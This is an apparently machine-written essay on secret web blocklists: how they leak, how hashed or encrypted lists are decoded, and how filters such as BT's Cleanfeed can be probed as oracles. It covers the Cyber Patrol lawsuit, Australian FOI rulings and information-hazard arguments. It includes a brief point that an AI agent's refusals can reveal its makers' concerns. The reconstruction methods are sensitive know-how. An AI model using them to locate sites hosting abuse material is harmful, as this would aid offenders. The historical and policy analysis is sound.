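# Secret blocklists that leak or are reconstructed, and whether the list itself is a hazard

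## What a secret blocklist is and how it becomes known

A blocklist, called a blacklist in older sources, is a list of web addresses, names or keywords that a filter blocks. Police forces, regulators, copyright holders and software companies compile blocklists against child abuse images, pirated football, malware, gambling or news that a government dislikes, and many of them keep the contents secret. But since the 1990s, people with copies have leaked lists, programmers have decoded the ones stored inside commercial products, and researchers have rebuilt others by testing which addresses a filter blocks. These exposures led to an argument about whether a blocklist is itself dangerous, because it tells readers where to find the blocked material. Operators of AI agents now face a version of the same argument, since an agent's refusals to open certain sources may reveal which sources its makers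 worry about.

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) divides blocking into three jobs: deciding what to stop, recognising it in the traffic, and interfering with it. Often one organisation decides what to stop and another recognises it, and copies of the blocklist exist because the file passes between them.

### Addresses, names and fingerprints

*Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes how a browser fetches a single page, `example.com/index.html`. That string is a URL (uniform resource locator), the address of one page or file. The part before the slash is the domain, the name of the site. Computers connect to each other using numerical IP addresses, so the browser first looks up `example.com` in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that gives the IP address for each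 domain. It then connects to the server at that address and requests the page. The paper lists eight ways to break this sequence, including a browser that never sends the request and a directory that returns the wrong address.

An entry on a blocklist can be a page, a domain or an IP address, and the choice determines how much other material is blocked along with the target. Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* cites a survey of .com, .net and .org names in which 87.3% of sites shared their IP address with at least one other site, and 69.8% with fifty or more. Blocking by IP address therefore tends to cause overblocking, the blocking of harmless or lawful material. Page-level entries avoid this, but they are harder to enforce on HTTPS connections, which encrypt the page part of the address. An internet provider can usually see which site a customer is visiting but not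 which page.

A filter can hide the entries on its blocklist by storing only their hashes. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a text that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, except by guessing the text and checking whether its hash matches. The filter computes the hash of each address a user requests and looks for it in the list. It blocks the same addresses as it would with a readable list, but an engineer who opens the file sees only the hashes.

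### Who holds a copy

Blocking commonly happens at one of three points, and each puts copies in different hands.

A filter program or browser on the user's device can check each address before sending the request. If the program carries the list, every customer has a copy, usually a scrambled one. The internet provider can instead check addresses in its DNS directory or in equipment that inspects traffic. The provider then has the copy, and its customers see only the effects of the blocking. A search engine can also drop the listed addresses from its results. The search company then has the copy, and users can't tell a removed page from one that never ranked.

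In practice one list often goes to all three. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for reports of child abuse images, supplies its list to internet providers, filter makers, search companies, hosting firms and others. According to the IWF's *URL List* page, the list held about 6,900 addresses on a given day in 2025 and 260,699 different ones over the year, which implies that an average address stayed on it for about ten days. Analysts update the list twice a day, and the IWF asks members to refresh their copies at least every 24 hours. Police forces and partner hotlines abroad can also get the list, as can members' subsidiaries and customers. The IWF's licence contract forbids the holder to "produce, publish, sell, let, lend or otherwise disclose" the list.

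*Zugang zu den nicht öffentlichen Teilen der Liste jugendgefährdender Medien* (2021), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes how Germany's index of media harmful to young people was similarly shared. The sections covering books, films and games on disc were public. The sections covering websites were secret, but the authority gave makers of filter software a file of foreign addresses from them, and the large search companies had agreed to drop the listed addresses from their results. Members of parliament wanted to make sure that their own websites did not link to anything on the index, but they had no right to see the secret sections.

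### Leak, decoding, probing

In a hypothetical case, a town library runs a crossword competition and lends each entrant a tablet. A small firm supplies a filter that blocks forty web pages containing the solutions, including `crosswords.example/answers/july`. The firm keeps the addresses secret because entrants could use them to find the solutions.

A secret list leaks when someone who holds a copy publishes it, deliberately or through carelessness. If a librarian posts the firm's spreadsheet online, all forty entries become readable at once, including the ones nobody would have guessed. This takes no technical skill. The Australian regulator's list leaked in 2009. More recently, according to heise online's *39C3*, a misconfiguration at an internet provider exposed the list of the CUII, a private German body through which copyright holders and internet providers agree on sites to block.

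Decoding means recovering a readable list from an encrypted or hashed copy inside a product. Suppose the tablets store the forty entries as hashes. An entrant copies the file, lists 500 addresses that might carry crossword solutions, hashes each one and compares the results with the file. Twenty-eight match. The 500 addresses are the candidate set, meaning the addresses a tester guesses might be on the list. The twelve entries outside that set stay unreadable, but the entrant knows how many are left and can keep guessing for years on a home computer, where the firm can neither see the attempts nor slow them down. In 2014, someone decoded Germany's hashed index by guessing. If the list is encrypted instead, the filter must have access to the key to decrypt it, so anyone who finds the key can read all forty entries.

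The firm could respond by moving the list to its own server, so that the tablets hold no copy. The entrant would then have to reconstruct the list by probing, which means submitting many addresses to the filter and noting which it blocks. With the same 500 candidates, the entrant finds the same twenty-eight pages, because even a perfect probe finds only the candidates that are on the list. This time, however, the entrant can't tell how many entries are missing. Every query also passes through the firm's server, so staff can count the queries and cut off anyone who sends too many.

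In the probing case, the filter serves as an oracle, a term Clayton takes from the study of security protocols, where it means a system that answers any number of questions accurately, whatever the consequences. Real filters are imperfect oracles because some limit the number of questions and others give ambiguous answers. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* (Master and Spafford, 2026) notes that some blockers show the user a notice, while others make the block look like a failed connection, which makes their activity harder for researchers to detect. After the German copyright list came out, some of the providers involved switched to blocks that users could not tell from an ordinary outage, according to heise online.

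How much of a list a tester can recover by guessing depends heavily on the set of candidates they have to test. Domains are comparatively easy to guess because large catalogues of registered domains exist. Page addresses are harder because the tester needs the exact string after the slash. Blocking specific pages instead of whole domains therefore makes a list harder to reconstruct, and it also avoids blocking innocent pages on the same domain.

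A leaked list is also a good starting point for probing, which shows which of its entries are genuine and still in force. The student behind a public website about the German copyright blocks started from a leaked copy and runs a script that regularly checks whether it is up to date, according to heise online's *Schoolchildren criticize "vigilante justice" by the Copyright Clearing House*.

### The list as a guide

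The claim examined here is that a list compiled to keep people away from material is also a checked guide to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to potent ideas or data raises the risk even though they are already "known". Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to find the ones that work, so anyone who points to a promising subset does part of the adversary's search. He therefore considers it a mistake to assume that information already in the public domain can do no further harm.

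A blocklist fits this description rather well. Every entry is already on the open internet, but the list adds selection and checking. Clayton points out that site names often falsely suggest child abuse material, and that someone using the filter as an oracle can tell which sites trained analysts have confirmed. The German legislature kept the online parts of its index secret for the same reason, to prevent their use as a *Wegweiser* (signpost). When someone sued for access, an administrative court in Cologne ruled in 2013 that the applicant's identity and purpose made no difference, and so even legislators could not see the list, because released information could reach the young people the law protects.

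Bostrom says explicitly that he is cataloguing possible harms, not estimating how common or serious they are, so his account describes a mechanism but not the size of its effect. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire. An adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable, and a censored book often finds more readers. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. By this reasoning, a list known to be secret may attract more effort than an open one would.

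### What secrecy hides

The opposing claim has two parts: that secrecy hides errors and abuse, and that people who want the material can find it anyway.

In 2011, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression argued that if a state keeps its blocklist secret, outsiders can hardly judge whether it is blocking for a legitimate purpose. He called on states to publish their lists and explain why blocking each site is necessary and justified. He treated child abuse material as the one clear case where blocking is justified, provided the law is precise and an independent tribunal or regulator reviews the blocking.

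Italy's Piracy Shield system requires internet providers to block, within 30 minutes, any address that a copyright holder reports for illegal streaming, and nobody checks the report beforehand. In February 2024, blocking a single IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. The regulator, AGCOM, does not publish the list and has reportedly refused several freedom-of-information requests for it. Owners can ask for a block to be lifted, but they first have to discover it. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, found that the blocks had caught hundreds of legitimate websites. The study was possible only because a copy of the list had turned up on a public code-sharing site.

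The German copyright blocklist became outdated while it was secret. In heise online's *Why a student is campaigning for more transparency when blocking domains*, the student says that the grounds for blocking no longer held for at least a third of the sites, and that the CUII later released 37 domains it had wrongly blocked for months or years. His count deserves some caution because he campaigns against the system, but the releases are hard to explain if the blocks were sound.

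The IWF, which keeps a blocklist, states that blocking protects people from stumbling on abuse images by accident, but that no known technology can stop determined criminals who are looking for them, and only removing the images at the source can. Even if a determined person can eventually find the images without a list, they may find them sooner with one, and Bostrom's argument is about the time saved.

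A blocklist can be kept secret and still be open to limited checks. Outside auditors inspect how the IWF compiles its list. The German authority offered to compare individual links from members' websites with its secret index. Since 2025 AGCOM has run a web page where anyone can look up a single address. The page helps owners who suspect their sites are blocked, but Sommese and colleagues describe it as "oracle-like". They used it to confirm thousands of leaked entries by hand, slowed only by a test meant to keep out automated queries. People probing a list can use any lookup service meant for site owners, unless it restricts who may ask or how often.

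### Three separate questions

People who argue about secret blocklists tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether an outsider can obtain the list depends on who holds copies, in what form, and how freely the filter responds to queries. A technical demonstration can settle this for a given product.

Showing that a blocklist can be extracted is little evidence that it helps people find the blocked material. Judging that requires knowing how hard the material would be to find without the list, how many entries still work, and whether anyone has used the list to find the material. A six-month-old copy is a poor guide if entries last ten days, and even a current list of football streams adds almost nothing if any fan can find them in a minute.

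The evidence that secrecy does harm consists of wrongly blocked sites, how long they stayed blocked, and whether anyone could have found the mistakes without seeing the list. The list can still be hazardous even if secrecy does a lot of harm, since someone could use a list with a third of its entries wrong to find the sites that were correctly blocked.

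## 1996–2003: The first decoded lists and two opposite legal answers

Companies began selling filtering programs to parents, schools and employers in the 1990s, and outsiders soon decoded the blocklists inside them. The programs ran on customers' computers and stored their lists in encrypted files. Eddy Jansson, a Swedish programmer, took apart two of them, CyberSitter and NetNanny, and described the results in essays in 1998 and 1999. Early in 2000, Peacefire, an American youth rights group that opposed filtering, decoded two more, X-Stop and I-Gear. Bennett Haselton of Peacefire reported this in Linux Today's *Cyber Patrol sues codebreakers*.

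Cyber Patrol, the program that ended up in court, was made by Microsystems Software, then owned by the toy company Mattel. The Censorware Project, a group that examined filters ("censorware" was the critics' word for them), put Cyber Patrol's blocklist at more than 50,000 entries and noted that the company did not notify the sites it blocked. Jansson had started work on the program but dropped it when the mathematics got too complicated to be fun. In January 2000 he asked Matthew Skala, a Canadian graduate student, to help. The work then took the two about six weeks of spare time, according to Skala's *Cyber Patrol break FAQ* (2001). On 11 March they published an essay of about forty pages, along with three programs that demonstrated their methods.

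### Why the encryption failed

Jansson and Skala (2000), in *The Breaking of Cyber Patrol® 4*, first ran statistics on the encrypted list and found bytes repeating at intervals of six or seven, which hinted at a weak cipher. They could have worked from there, but it was easier to find the decryption code in Cyber Patrol itself, which was on every customer's disk because the program had to decrypt the list to use it. They rewrote that code as a separate program. The key was only eight bits long, which allows 256 possible keys, but they pointed out that a longer one would have helped little, because Cyber Patrol also contained the steps for working out the key.

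Skala thinks any program that reads its own encrypted files without outside help must contain the key, and that someone patient enough to study the program will find it. This holds even for a good modern cipher, which might take trillions of years to break without the key. The maker can tangle the code to slow the search. Microsystems patched Cyber Patrol so that the published tool stopped working, but the patch came out so fast that Skala assumed the changes were minor and the same techniques would work again.

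Hashing protects a list better because it leaves no key to find. Cyber Patrol used something like hashing for part of its list, though Skala says the scheme had serious mathematical flaws. When an entry covered only some of the pages on a server, he and Jansson always recovered the server but sometimes not the directory. To find the missing directories, they would have had to crawl the sites and collect candidate addresses to test.

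Skala estimated that even a well-designed hashed list would not stay secret for long. Many linked computers could test trillions of possible addresses in a few months, enough to cover essentially the whole web at the time. He thought people like himself and Jansson could still "just barely" break the best stand-alone filter he could imagine. The alternative he saw was to keep the list on a central server that answered too slowly for mass guessing. This would protect the list, but a user could still disable the filter by interfering with its messages to the server.

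### What was on the list

Cyber Patrol sorted its entries into twelve named categories, such as "Partial Nudity", "Intolerance" and "Satanic or Cult". Four more categories were labeled only "Reserved", and parents and librarians could not turn off two of them or learn what they were for. Jansson and Skala thought this created an opportunity for foul play.

They found mostly carelessness. Many entries blocked addresses that the offending site had since left, which suggested that nobody reviewed a block once it was added. Some sites seemed to have been added by automated searches that no person had checked. The "Militant or Extremist" category blocked almost anything to do with war, guns or explosions, including fireworks displays and organisations opposed to nuclear war. The list also filed some atheist sites under the Satanic label and a discussion group about the science fiction writer Philip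 K. Dick under drug culture.

Skala openly opposes filtering on principle, which is a reason to treat his examples with some care. But he also reports that he and Jansson were surprised to find no clear evidence of a political agenda, because people had caught other filter makers singling out gay rights and feminist sites.

The company replied that Cyber Patrol blocked only the objectionable parts of sites. According to Skala, most entries in the version he decoded blocked a whole IP address, a minority blocked a directory and almost none blocked a single page. His own website was one directory on a server that thousands of other people used, so blocking the server's address would have blocked their sites too. He invited the company to publish the list and prove him wrong. It did not, so customers could find out who was right only by testing the product or reading the decoded list.

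Haselton tested several filter companies, including Cyber Patrol's, without decoding their lists. He copied anti-gay statements from the websites of well-funded organisations onto anonymous pages and reported those pages as hate speech. The companies agreed to block them. Skala writes that when Haselton then reported the original pages, the response was much less favourable. Such a test can reveal a double standard, but not how many of 50,000 entries on a list are wrong.

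### The lawsuit

Microsystems and Mattel sued in Boston within days. They named Jansson, Skala and the two companies that hosted their websites, and asked for an injunction and damages they put at more than $75,000. They also wanted the hosting companies to identify everyone who had looked at the essay. Skala learned of the suit on 15 March from a reporter who emailed him for comment.

The published package displayed the blocklist and recovered the password that switched the filter off. The company publicly objected to the password recovery, but Skala points out that in court it sought to suppress the whole package, including the essay. He adds that Peacefire had for months been distributing simpler instructions for disabling Cyber Patrol, and that the company was telling reporters his software took a lot of skill to use while telling the court that it put pornography into children's hands.

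Skala believed he had done nothing illegal, but he could not afford to prove it against Mattel. He settled on 24 March, agreeing to stop distributing the work and to leave Microsystems' products alone. He also sold the company his share of the copyright for one Canadian dollar. Jansson's lawyer reached a similar settlement.

Four days later the judge issued the injunction that both sides had agreed to. The order (Harrington, 2000, *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online AB*) forbids the two men, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them, to publish the package. Harrington added that the case raised the profound social question of whether parents or "the purveyors of pornography" were to control the education of young children. He was concerned about children getting around the filter. He did not find that anyone would use the decoded list to look for blocked sites,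 and because the parties had settled, he did not rule on whether decoding it was lawful.

By then other people had copied the package to their own websites. Many did so before any word of a lawsuit, and many more copies appeared once the suit began, which fits Bostrom's warning that clumsy suppression attracts readers. Three people connected with Peacefire who hosted copies appealed because they could not tell whether the injunction applied to them. In September the appeal court held, in an opinion by Judge Selya, that they had no right to appeal. According to Skala, the court did not decide whether the injunction bound them.

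### A temporary right to decode

Congress had meanwhile made decoding blocklists legally riskier. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. A blocklist can be such a work, so a critic might break the law just by decrypting one. The Act also lets the Librarian of Congress exempt particular classes of work for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

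In October 2000 the Librarian exempted two classes. One was for locks that had broken or become obsolete. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* defines the other as "Compilations consisting of lists of websites blocked by filtering software applications". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, observed in *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online, et al* (2000) that the Cyber Patrol case involved this type of activity. Skala says the Librarian's ruling mentions his case in its reasons for the exemption. Within days the Peacefire group had put its copies back online.

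Supporters of the exemption had to answer the objection that published blocklists do social harm. In *Censorware DMCA Exemption Reply Comment*, Finkelstein argued that filter companies could hardly complain when critics published addresses, because the companies had been handing out the addresses of sex sites their rivals failed to block, as a marketing tactic. This is a fair criticism of the companies' sincerity, but it is weaker evidence that published lists are harmless. A decoded list contains tens of thousands of addresses sorted by subject, many more than a company would pick to embarrass a competitor.

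The exemption lifted only the ban on bypassing the technical protection on a blocklist. Other laws still applied to anyone who investigated one, and it was unclear whether the exemption protected people who made decoding tools for others. It did not help Skala, who was still bound by his settlement.

The exemption was also temporary. It expired after three years, and the Librarian then had to decide afresh whether to grant one (U.S. Copyright Office, 2003). Library associations asked for an extension, arguing that nothing showed the market had fixed the original problem. Opponents answered that the record did not justify any exemption and that granting one posed real threats. The Librarian renewed it in October 2003 but limited it to commercially marketed filters that block access to websites. The new wording excluded lists used only to protect a computer or network from damage or only to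 block email. Critics could therefore still decode a list that determined what a library's readers could see, but not a list of malware sites or spammers.

Finkelstein's supporting submission, *Censorware Exemption Reply Comment*, records that the library groups proposed the 2003 wording again for the next period. This time the Librarian did not renew it, and from 2006 people who decoded blocklists to criticise them no longer had an explicit exemption from the ban.

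### Australia's list

In June 2002, while the American exemption was in force, an Australian tribunal ruled that the public could not see a government blocklist. The applicants had no copy of the list and wanted the regulator to give them the addresses, whereas the American exemption concerned people who already had a locked copy and wanted to read it.

The regulator, the Australian Broadcasting Authority (ABA), began investigating complaints about internet material in January 2000. It applied Australia's film classification categories. "R" meant adults only, "X" meant explicit sex between consenting adults, and "RC", for refused classification, covered child abuse images and, among other things, detailed instruction in crime. When prohibited material was on an Australian server, the ABA ordered the host to take it down. When X or RC material was on a foreign server, the ABA sent the address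 to the makers of approved filter programs. Internet providers had to offer their customers one of these filters, but customers did not have to install it.

Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a civil liberties group, had noticed that nobody was publishing the decisions, and in February 2000 it filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The ABA first quoted a fee of $4,600, according to EFA's *FOI Request on ABA* (2002), and the group narrowed its request until the fee fell to $892. It asked for two months of complaints, classification decisions, take-down notices and notices to filter makers. The ABA found 175 documents and released 31 in full and 144 in part, with web addresses and other identifying details blacked out.

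EFA appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Two tribunal members heard the case over two days in July 2001 and took eleven months to decide it. *Electronic Frontiers Australia Inc. and Australian Broadcasting Authority* (Forgie and Way, 2002) shows how small the scheme was. By the end of February 2000, the ABA had received 85 complaints, issued 18 final take-down notices and passed just over thirty items to filter makers.

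### The case for keeping it secret

Richard Fraser, who managed the ABA section that handled complaints, gave evidence that he had taken a sample of the withheld material and put its addresses, site names and page titles into a search engine. The searches found the exact item in a number of cases, and in nearly all cases they returned many links to other material that was probably prohibited. He said that without such details, finding the material would be "pretty much 'hit and miss'". He and Andree Wright, the ABA's director of policy and content regulation, also testified that an address could still work after a take-down notice, because the owner could move the material to a foreign server and keep the same address, even one ending in .au.

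Fraser's test was the nearest thing to an experiment in the case. It showed that someone who has the withheld details can find the material, or more like it, but it did not compare that person with someone using ordinary search terms. Under cross-examination, Fraser agreed that the internet held a large quantity of accessible, potentially prohibited material that the ABA had never investigated, which suggests that people could find much of it without details from the ABA.

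Wright said that if the ABA released the addresses it had sent to filter makers, the result could be an "Australian black list" that would interest paedophiles internationally. She also feared that people would be attracted to "forbidden fruit". In her previous job at the film classification office, she had seen distributors delighted when a film was first refused and then allowed, because this made people want to see it.

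The film example shows that a ban can advertise a film, but it is weaker than it sounds because the Australian authorities accepted that risk and published the titles of banned films. The worry about paedophiles is harder to dismiss. The ABA's deputy chairman wrote in a paper that most of the early take-down notices concerned refused material, predominantly sexual and with "underage connotations". Wright did not describe any case in which an offender had used a published list.

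Wright's most concrete evidence concerned INHOPE, an international association of hotlines that pass reports of illegal material to the country hosting it. The ABA had joined the association. Wright testified that INHOPE had clearly said it would neither send material to the ABA nor accept it unless the ABA could guarantee that the addresses would stay secret. She thought child welfare agencies would hesitate too, because they regard each viewing of an abuse image as a further abuse of the child.

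### The case for disclosure

Irene Graham, executive director of Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), argued its case. She told the tribunal that the group was not seeking child abuse material, which was illegal to possess, and that she did not expect to get those addresses. In a hearing extract printed in EFA's *Veil of Secrecy Remains Over Internet Censorship* (2002), she proposed that the ABA identify the documents concerning such material so that the tribunal could exempt them and consider only the rest.

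Fraser agreed that some of the withheld details belonged to pages classified below R, which were not prohibited. The ABA had blacked them out as "closely related" to prohibited material, because a similar address or title might lead a reader to it. According to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *AAT decision in FOI case* (2002), the withheld information included details of pages rated MA15+, a category below R.

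Australians could look up which films the censors had refused, and Graham said that hiding banned web addresses was like forbidding people to know that the censors had refused *Salò*. She also argued that programmers could develop filters that stopped only illegal material, but not while the ABA kept its decisions secret. Wright had cited the absence of appeals against the ABA's decisions as a sign that industry and the public were satisfied. The group later pointed out that the law did not require anyone to tell the owner of a banned page the reasons for the ban, which made appeals difficult.

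### What the tribunal decided

The Freedom of Information Act exempted a document if its release "would, or could reasonably be expected to" have a substantial adverse effect on an agency's operations, unless release was on balance in the public interest. Earlier courts had held that an expectation was reasonable if it was not irrational, absurd or ridiculous, and that judges should not turn the test into a calculation of probability. "Substantial" meant real rather than nominal. So the ABA did not have to show that harm to its own work was more likely than not.

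Forgie and Way upheld the refusal, mainly because they expected that publishing the addresses would reduce the number of complaints the ABA received. The ABA did little searching of its own and relied on people to report material. Forgie and Way thought the public would report much less because of a perception, "rightly or wrongly", that the list would encourage certain people to seek the material out. They also expected the INHOPE hotlines to stop passing on reports. With fewer complaints, the ABA could issue fewer take-down notices, refer less material to the police and send fewer addresses to filter makers.

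On this reasoning, the words "rightly or wrongly" meant the ABA could keep the list secret even if it was harmless, so long as enough people believed it was dangerous and stopped reporting. Forgie and Way thought it reasonably likely that someone with an address could still reach material after a take-down. But they did not find that anyone would use the list that way, or say how many people might.

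They ruled on all the addresses together, although Graham had proposed separating out the child abuse material. They did not doubt EFA's motives, and called the development of better filters a worthwhile and proper use of the information. But under the Act a person's reasons for asking did not affect the right of access, so they had to treat release to one applicant as release to the world at large. The Cologne court that refused access to Germany's index in 2013 reasoned similarly. A rule like this prevents an agency from favouring applicants it likes, but it also rules out the compromise of showing the list to a trustworthy critic on conditions.

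Forgie and Way conceded that secrecy had significant costs. Australians who knew that a film was banned could see it abroad and judge whether the censors were applying the rules fairly. When internet addresses were kept secret, they wrote, the public "may not know what it may not see", and nobody outside the ABA could check that it was suppressing only prohibited material. They did not question the ABA's integrity, but they accepted that secrecy alone could undermine public confidence. At the hearing, Forgie had said that the situation reminded her of *1984*. They still found that the damage disclosure would do to the scheme outweighed these costs, but they described the issues as "of some difficulty" and hoped that a forthcoming review of the law would address them.

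The evidence for that damage was stronger for the hotlines than for the public. Wright had attended INHOPE's meetings and could report its position directly, but she also said that most complaints did not come from hotlines. Most came from the public, and on those the tribunal had only the officials' opinion, with no survey, no testimony from anyone who had complained, and no example from a country that had published such a list. The hotlines had no experience of publication either, since Wright said her INHOPE colleagues had refused similar requests because they could not guarantee the security of the information. The Australian list did not leak until 2009, so in 2002 the tribunal could only predict the effects of publication.

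### The law changes anyway

The ABA had won, but two weeks later, on 27 June 2002, the government introduced a bill to exempt such documents from the Freedom of Information Act altogether. The explanatory memorandum argued that if the ABA had to disclose the addresses, its job of regulating online content "would be largely frustrated". Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Amendments to FOI Act* (2003) points out that the tribunal had just confirmed that the ABA did not have to disclose them.

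Before the bill, the ABA blacked out the address and released the rest of the page. The bill exempted from release the whole of any document that contained a copy of prohibited material or was "likely to facilitate access" to it, for instance by naming a site. It applied to the ABA, the film classification office and the two classification boards. It also removed the requirement to weigh harm against public interest, which the tribunal had found so difficult.

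Government members defended the bill as a protection against child abuse images. One told parliament that without it, anyone could use the Act to obtain them. Given the ruling, this was wrong about the addresses. EFA also thought it absurd to suppose that officials would hand out images that were illegal to distribute. Lindsay Tanner, speaking for the Labor opposition, said there was no evidence that anyone was using information requests to obtain the addresses of illegal sites. According to EFA, the only request the ABA had received in three years about the classification of internet content came from EFA itself.

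Some observers suspected that the list might not stay limited to abuse material. In October 2002 Kate Mackenzie, an editor at *The Australian IT*, noted that a state police minister had recently called for websites run by protesters against the World Trade Organization to be shut down. She thought this made it more interesting to know what the government was banning. Her message appears in McCullagh (2002), *Australian government alters FOIA to conceal Net-censorship*.

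The blacked-out documents still showed dates, reference numbers, classifications and short descriptions, and EFA had used them to check what the minister told parliament. It concluded that his report on the first quarter of 2000 had understated the number of complaints. Later, without using the documents, it found a bigger discrepancy. The official report for the first half of 2001 counted 23 items of child abuse material on Australian sites, but the minister's answers to questions in the Senate gave 13. EFA wanted the ABA's records to find out which figure was right. EFA was a committed opponent of the scheme, but anyone with the documents could repeat these checks, none of which required seeing an address.

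The Senate passed the bill on 9 September 2003 with the votes of the government and four independents, against Labor, the Democrats and the Greens. Seven weeks later the Librarian of Congress renewed the American exemption for another three years.

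## 2004–2008: How BT's filter revealed the sites it was blocking

Skala had thought a blocklist would be safer on a central server than inside a program that customers could take apart. In June 2004 BT, one of Britain's largest internet providers, put a blocklist on its own network equipment. Its filter, known inside the company as Cleanfeed, was meant to stop home customers from reaching the child abuse pages on the IWF's list, by accident or on purpose. Within a year Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed that an ordinary customer could use the filter to locate blocked sites.

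EDRi's *Euro ISPA warns against BT web block-list* (2004) reports that by August 2004 BT had disclosed neither the sites Cleanfeed blocked nor how it filtered them, and that the British and European associations of internet providers were asking for details. BT did publish a count of blocked attempts to open listed sites, which Pinsent Masons' *Vast numbers seek child porn says BT* gives as 230,000 between 21 June and 13 July, or about 10,000 a day. A Home Office minister called the figure "deeply shocking". But it included repeated attempts by the same people, and BT kept no record of who they were, so it's unclear from the count how many customers were looking for abuse images and how many had clicked on a link by mistake.

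### Two stages

A provider can block very precisely by checking every page request against a list of page addresses, but it has to buy enough machines to handle all its customers' web traffic, plus spares in case some fail. Blocking by domain or IP address is cheaper but much less precise. Clayton gives the example of GeoCities, a free hosting service, where blocking the domain to stop one site would have blocked about three million others.

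BT's filter worked in two stages. First, BT looked up the IP address of every site on the IWF's list and set its routers to divert web traffic for those addresses to a proxy, a machine that fetches web pages on customers' behalf. All other traffic went straight out to the internet. The proxy then checked the exact page a customer had asked for. If the page was on the list, the customer got an ordinary "page unavailable" error. If not, the proxy fetched it as usual.

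Suppose a hosting firm keeps 200 websites at one IP address, and the list contains one page on one of them. BT sends requests for all 200 sites through a proxy, which blocks that page and lets everything else through. BT needs only enough proxies to handle the small share of traffic that goes to suspect addresses.

Clayton had to piece this design together from several accounts and warned that minor details might be wrong. Nine years later, Arnold (2014) confirmed the two stages in the High Court judgment *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*. He added that BT paid a six-figure sum for the system and that the IWF sends its list to providers in encrypted form.

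BT was uneasy about keeping a readable list on the proxy. Journalists reported that the machine held an "encrypted form", which Clayton took to mean hashes. But hashing page addresses on the proxy did not keep the first stage secret, because routers need actual IP addresses to divert traffic, and any customer could observe the diversion.

### Why the detour was visible

When a customer sent traffic to a suspect IP address, a machine inside BT's network replied in place of the website. Traffic to any other address continued towards its destination. A customer could tell the two routes apart without requesting a page. Clayton wrote a program that sent short test messages to many IP addresses and sorted the addresses by the route the messages had taken.

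He called the filter an oracle because a customer could use it to check whether BT's list included anything at any given IP address. The same weakness can arise in any system that visibly treats listed items differently, including an AI agent that refuses to open certain sources.

IPv4, the version of the internet's numbering system then in use, had about 4.3 billion IP addresses, so a tester could in principle try them all instead of having to guess, as with page addresses. A positive result showed that something at the IP address was on the list, but not which page or even which website.

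### The experiment

The law ruled out most tests of Cleanfeed. Fetching an indecent image of a child is a serious crime in Britain, so a researcher who got around the filter would have committed an offence. Clayton proposed adding a test site with lawful pictures to the list, but he did not get permission. He observed that this left the experiments to people who consumed or supplied the illegal material, and they were unlikely to publish their results. Finding out which addresses BT diverted was lawful, however, because it could be done without opening any of the sites.

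He tested a block of 256 neighbouring IP addresses belonging to a Russian hosting company with a bad reputation. BT was diverting traffic to 17 of them. He looked these up in a public directory of websites by IP address, which listed 91 site names for nine of them and none for the other eight. BT's entries for those eight might have been out of date because the content had moved, or the addresses might have held sites under domain endings the directory did not cover, such as .ru.

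He also looked up the addresses that BT was not diverting. More of these lookups returned no names, but the names that did appear looked similar to those on the diverted addresses. He could not tell whether the undiverted sites were harmless or the IWF hadn't come across them. Someone going by names alone would have had trouble separating the two groups, so the filter's behaviour provided information that the directory did not.

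### From 256 addresses to a country

Clayton's program could test up to 98 addresses a second over a dial-up telephone connection. At that rate the Russian block takes less than three seconds. He put the number of Russian IP addresses at about 8.3 million, which gives

8,300,000 ÷ 98 ≈ 84,700 seconds ≈ 23.5 hours.

Russia was worth singling out because the IWF said a quarter of the websites it knew of were there. The necessary BT account was free, and he estimated that the phone call would cost less than £15. Testing all 4.3 billion possible addresses would have taken about 500 days, or 160 days without the roughly two-thirds that were unreachable at the time.

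The Russian figure is an extrapolation from the program's speed, but the calculation is simple and the task does not get harder as it grows. The 160-day figure matters less in practice, because many of the early results would be out of date by the end of the scan. A one-day scan of a single country would give fairly current results.

### What the experiment left open

Clayton and his colleagues did not visit the 91 sites, so the experiment did not establish what they contained. He thought it "fairly clear" that the filter would make illegal material substantially easier to find.

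His results don't quite support his other point, that the filter shows which sites IWF analysts have confirmed. BT diverted traffic to an IP address if even one page there was on the list, and one address in the experiment had 33 site names attached to it. Some of those sites may have had no listed pages. To narrow them down, a person would have had to request pages, risking a crime whenever the filter let one through. That risk may not deter someone seeking abuse images, but the filter was still a less precise guide than a leaked list would have been.

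Porter (2007), a network engineer, objected more bluntly in *Network Level Content Blocking (UK)*, a post to an operators' mailing list. He could not see the problem, because anyone who found a site this way still could not open it through the filter. But someone could run the scan from a filtered account and open the sites from an unfiltered one, and Clayton lists several ways round the filter itself. Porter also said that a bare IP address was "pretty useless" where many sites shared it. This is half right, because in the experiment the directory supplied names for nine of the 17 addresses and nothing for the other eight.

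The paper also offered no evidence that anybody had used Cleanfeed to find abuse images. It showed that a customer with some programming skill could recover part of BT's list at low cost, but it did not measure how much this would help an offender.

### Five defences and their costs

Of the ways Clayton considered that BT might stop the scan, the most effective was to send every customer's web requests through a proxy before routers picked out suspect traffic, so that there would be no separate detour to detect. One of BT's pay-as-you-go products already seemed to work like this, and the scan failed there. But BT would have needed proxies for all its customers, an expense the two-stage design avoided, and it was removing compulsory proxies from its products for marketing reasons.

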